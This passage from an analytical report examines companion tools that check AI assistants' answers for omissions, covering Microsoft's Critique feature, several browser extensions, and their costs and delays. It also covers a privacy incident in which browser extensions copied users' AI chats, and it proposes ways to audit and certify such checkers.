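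Employers control access to Critique and Council. Users need a Copilot licence, and their organisation must belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. An administrator must also allow Anthropic's models, which turns on both features together. Microsoft opened the preview in March 2026. Its roadmap first listed general release for July, and the August version listed it for December.

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) reports a score 13.88% higher than that of Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. The largest gain was 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, compared with 2.58 for factual accuracy (Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*). This is encouraging because breadth is the category closest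 to omissions. However, a comparison with a rival's product can't show how much the second model contributed, and a score for finished reports doesn't measure detection or false-alarm rates.

Only one outside test of Critique appears to exist, and it is very small. CIAOPS's *Comparing LLMs in Copilot services* (2026) ran one prompt through each of Researcher's settings and had two AI tools grade the reports. Critique scored 9.30 out of 10, Claude alone 8.88, Council 7.83 and the automatic setting 7.63. In March, Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported that the automatic setting would use Critique by default. If it still did during the test, the 1.67-point gap between Critique and the automatic setting was only noise.

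### What browser extensions offer

Several small extensions offer a second opinion beside ChatGPT or other assistants. Their store listings show what the developers claim, not how well the products work.

Four of them check the statements in an answer. Pinock looks for broken links, citations that don't support a claim, and doubtful statistics, and can check each paragraph as it appears. DoubleChecks sends text the user selects to three AI systems for a verdict. LLM Cross-Checker reports whether other models agree with an answer, which is weak reassurance because models share many errors. Reality Check is advertised as giving live alerts about invented facts and manipulation. It isn't obvious why any of the four would flag the ibuprofen answer.

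Another four claim to look for omissions:

| Extension | When it runs | What the developer says it shows | Users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second View | When the user selects text | The main risk, a hidden assumption, missing context and a next step | 11 |
| KnowHow | During the conversation | A map of gaps, with a follow-up prompt for each | 5 |
| Caveat AI | When the user presses a button | Missing caveats, unsupported claims and a more careful answer | 5 |
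| Blackbird Scope | After every answer | Three scores, with flags for missing context and other problems | 3 |

The Chrome Web Store lists 24 users for these four products combined, and their few ratings are not useful evidence of accuracy. KnowHow is the closest to a companion checker because it runs without being asked and names specific gaps. Its follow-up prompts go to the primary assistant, so the missing information has to come from the same AI that left it out.

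Second View's developer argues that a model checking its own work can miss the same things again. That is a fair point, but the store listing doesn't name the model behind Second View, so a user can't tell whether it differs from the one that wrote the answer.

A ninth product, the Firefox extension YourAIGuard, partly covers omissions. It checks whether each ChatGPT answer mentions risks, effects on other people and, when appropriate, the need to consult an expert. It runs entirely on the user's device, using a small model that compares the meanings of sentences. Such a model might detect that an answer contains no warning, but it is unlikely to identify the specific warning that is missing, such as one about warfarin.

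No one appears to have published an independent accuracy test of any of these nine extensions. The research prototype AI Watchdog has had more testing than the products on sale.

### What a check costs

Forethought estimated the cost of checking everything a person reads. It assumed that the person reads 20 sentences every two minutes, or 600 an hour, and that the software makes five model calls per sentence. If each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments companies charge for), checking an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens, which Forethought thought was probably more than necessary.

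The table applies that estimate to list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, assuming that 80% of the tokens are input. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens with all four models, so a checker that reasons at length would cost more. The last column shows a cheaper design that makes five calls of 3,000 tokens each for the whole answer.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One hour of reading | Ten-sentence answer, checked by sentence | Ten-sentence answer, five calls in all |
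|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.54 | 0.9 cents | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $10.80 | 18 cents | 5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $43.20 | 72 cents | 22 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $54.00 | 90 cents | 27 cents |

The cheaper design also suits omissions better, because a missing fact doesn't belong to any one sentence. Using it to check 20 answers a day would cost about $1.60 a month with Luna, $32 with Sol and $162 with Astra. OpenAI charges an extra cent per web search, plus the tokens, so a single search would cost more than the rest of the check with Luna.

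LLM Cross-Checker charges $4.99 a month for unlimited checks. That would pay for about 90 of the five-call checks with Sol, or three a day, so a developer charging this price has to use cheap models or rely on customers running few checks. LLM Cross-Checker's $1.99 plan avoids this problem by having users pay the model companies themselves.

A checker could also reserve its best model for important answers. If Luna checked all 600 answers in a month and Astra rechecked the 10% about health, money or law, the monthly cost would be about $18. The saving depends on a cheap model identifying the important questions, which should be easier than finding what an answer left out.

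### How long the user would wait

Delay depends mostly on how many calls must run one after another. Suppose the five calls run in sequence, as the steps of enumerate-then-check do. At an assumed half a second to start and 100 tokens per second after that, a 600-token call takes 6.5 seconds, and all five take about 33 seconds.

At Forethought's reading speed, a ten-sentence answer takes a minute to read, so the flag would appear about halfway through. Starting the list while the assistant is still writing would save little time unless the assistant reasons first, because a 250-token answer would take only 2.5 seconds to write at 100 tokens per second.

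Anthropic sells a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for double the price. That would cut the wait to about 15 seconds, still much longer than the three seconds that AI Consult's developers achieved in Kenyan clinics. A check that reasoned for 6,000 tokens in a single call would take a minute at normal speed. Testing several facts in parallel would raise the cost but add little delay.

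### Who else reads the conversation

An extension that checks every answer has to read them all, including those about users' health, debts and relationships. The security company Koi documented a serious privacy failure involving Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with about 6 million Chrome users, a 4.7-star rating and a "Featured" badge from Google.

In July 2025, an automatic update to the extension added code that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. When someone opened one of these sites, the extension inserted a script that replaced the browser functions for sending and receiving data. The script copied each prompt and reply, and the extension sent them to the company's servers. It did this even when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the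 publisher, with more than 8 million users in total.

The case is especially relevant because the extension offered "AI protection", which warned people about sharing personal data and suspicious links in AI replies. Turning the warnings off did not stop the copying. The company mentioned "ChatAI communication" on the setup screen and presented the monitoring as protection, but said in its privacy policy that it disclosed prompts for marketing analytics. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it benefits from publicising the danger, but its report includes technical details that others can check.

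Criminals later copied a legitimate AI sidebar and added code that stole ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, according to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* reported that Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, which promised to help people use AI better, had secretly collected chats from about 100,000 users. Its developer had declared that the extension collected no data (ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms*).

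The developers of all eight Chrome checkers declare in the Chrome Web Store that they do not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Urban VPN's developer made the same declaration, and users have no easy way to tell which declarations are true. None of this suggests that the small checkers described above misuse data.

Checking only the text a user selects exposes less of the conversation, and the developers of Second View and DoubleChecks say their products send only that text. But users must then suspect an answer before the checker can read it. Even an honest developer may pass the text to a model company that has its own data rules. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default.

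### Running the model on the user's device

A local model can read every answer without sending any of them off the user's device. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) describes a working Firefox extension that tracks how someone searches the web and offers suggestions using a small model that runs in the browser. The extension was built for search, but a checker could have the same structure.

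Local models also make it safer to give a checker personal information. The person with the sore back might reasonably refuse to upload a list of medicines to an extension developer, but could keep the list on a laptop. A local checker could compare it with a downloaded database of drug interactions and flag the warfarin without sending the list to anyone.

Searching online would weaken this protection, because it reveals what the user is asking about. *As We May Search* (2026) recommends sending an outside index only what it needs to find the material, not the user's query. Downloading a whole database in advance reveals even less, but the copy wouldn't include current information such as today's mortgage rates.

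Hardware is a larger obstacle. Models that run in a browser take up from about 1 gigabyte to more than 8, according to *The Web-CLI* (2026). Chrome can supply Google's small Gemini Nano model on computers but not on phones. Google's *The Prompt API* lists the requirements as 22 gigabytes of free storage and either a graphics processor with more than 4 gigabytes of memory or at least 16 gigabytes of RAM and four processor cores. Using Gemini Nano to check Gemini would protect privacy but provide little independence, since Google makes both models and can update the local one.

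Small models are probably much worse at noticing omissions, which often takes specialist knowledge, so the success of weak wardens against manipulation probably doesn't carry over to this task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device model with roughly 3 billion parameters, notes that apps typically show such a model's output directly to users, without server-side moderation or a fallback model. A local checker's false alarms would also reach its user unfiltered.

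Developers also can't rely on published rankings to choose a method. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared ways of detecting false statements on two 3-billion-parameter models. Methods that ranked high on one model tended to rank low on the other (rank correlation −0.80), and a simple word-based method was competitive with far more complex ones. The study covered only two models, but the result is a good reason to test a local checker on the exact model it will use.

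### Who checks the checker

A companion checker also influences its user through its choice of which missing facts to flag. It could promote a bank, a medicine or a political view this way even if every flag were accurate. For example, a checker paid for by a lender might never mention that lender's fees. Users would have trouble noticing such a pattern.

Audits could catch some of this. For AI assistants, Forethought suggests "flip tests", in which a tester changes only the organisation or ideology named in a scenario and checks whether the response changes. A tester could give a checker the same mortgage answer under two lenders' names, or present the same text as coming from ChatGPT and from Claude. A fair checker should show the same flags each time.

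An audit should also publish error rates. Measuring a detection rate of 37% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 360 answers with known omissions. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 6% to within 2 points requires about 540 complete answers. If an expert spends ten minutes on each answer, one subject takes 150 hours. Auditors would have to keep some of the answers secret, or developers could tune their checkers to pass.

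The Urban VPN update shows why a single audit is not enough. Google had to review the extension before awarding its badge, but the badge remained after the extension began copying chats. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certification that others can verify and revoke, covering, for example, what data an AI agent collects and which tools it can use. A checker's certificate could apply to one version and lapse when the developer changes the model, the instructions or the data the checker sends.

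Audits will not settle what counts as an omission on a disputed question, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, because reasonable people will disagree about which missing facts matter most. Publishing the checker's instructions and a sample of its flags would at least let critics look for a pattern. Forethought expects public figures who score badly on rating tools to attack the ratings or even build rival tools. Companies that provide AI assistants might respond the same way to a checker that criticizes their answers.

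### Access to the assistant's answers

A browser extension can read an answer from the page without the provider's cooperation. But a page redesign can break the extension, and a provider could deliberately make the text harder to extract. Extensions also can't normally read answers in a provider's phone app, so users there would have to copy the answer into another app or share a screenshot.

A provider's terms may forbid automated extraction of its assistant's output. Such a clause might be meant to stop rivals from collecting answers in bulk, but its wording could also cover a checker that reads one answer for the person who asked for it. A provider could remove the doubt by explicitly allowing user-authorised checkers, or by offering them a connection that shares the answer and its sources. This is worthwhile even if few people use checkers. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers,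 which let someone intervene in an AI agent's actions, are useful even if few people adopt them.

European law gives users some rights over their data but no general right to connect a checker. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, data they have provided, but a company normally has a month to respond, and the right may not cover the assistant's replies. The Digital Markets Act is more promising because it requires "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, to give users and the third parties they authorise continuous, real-time access to data that users provide or generate. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a checker's developer could not rely on it for every assistant.
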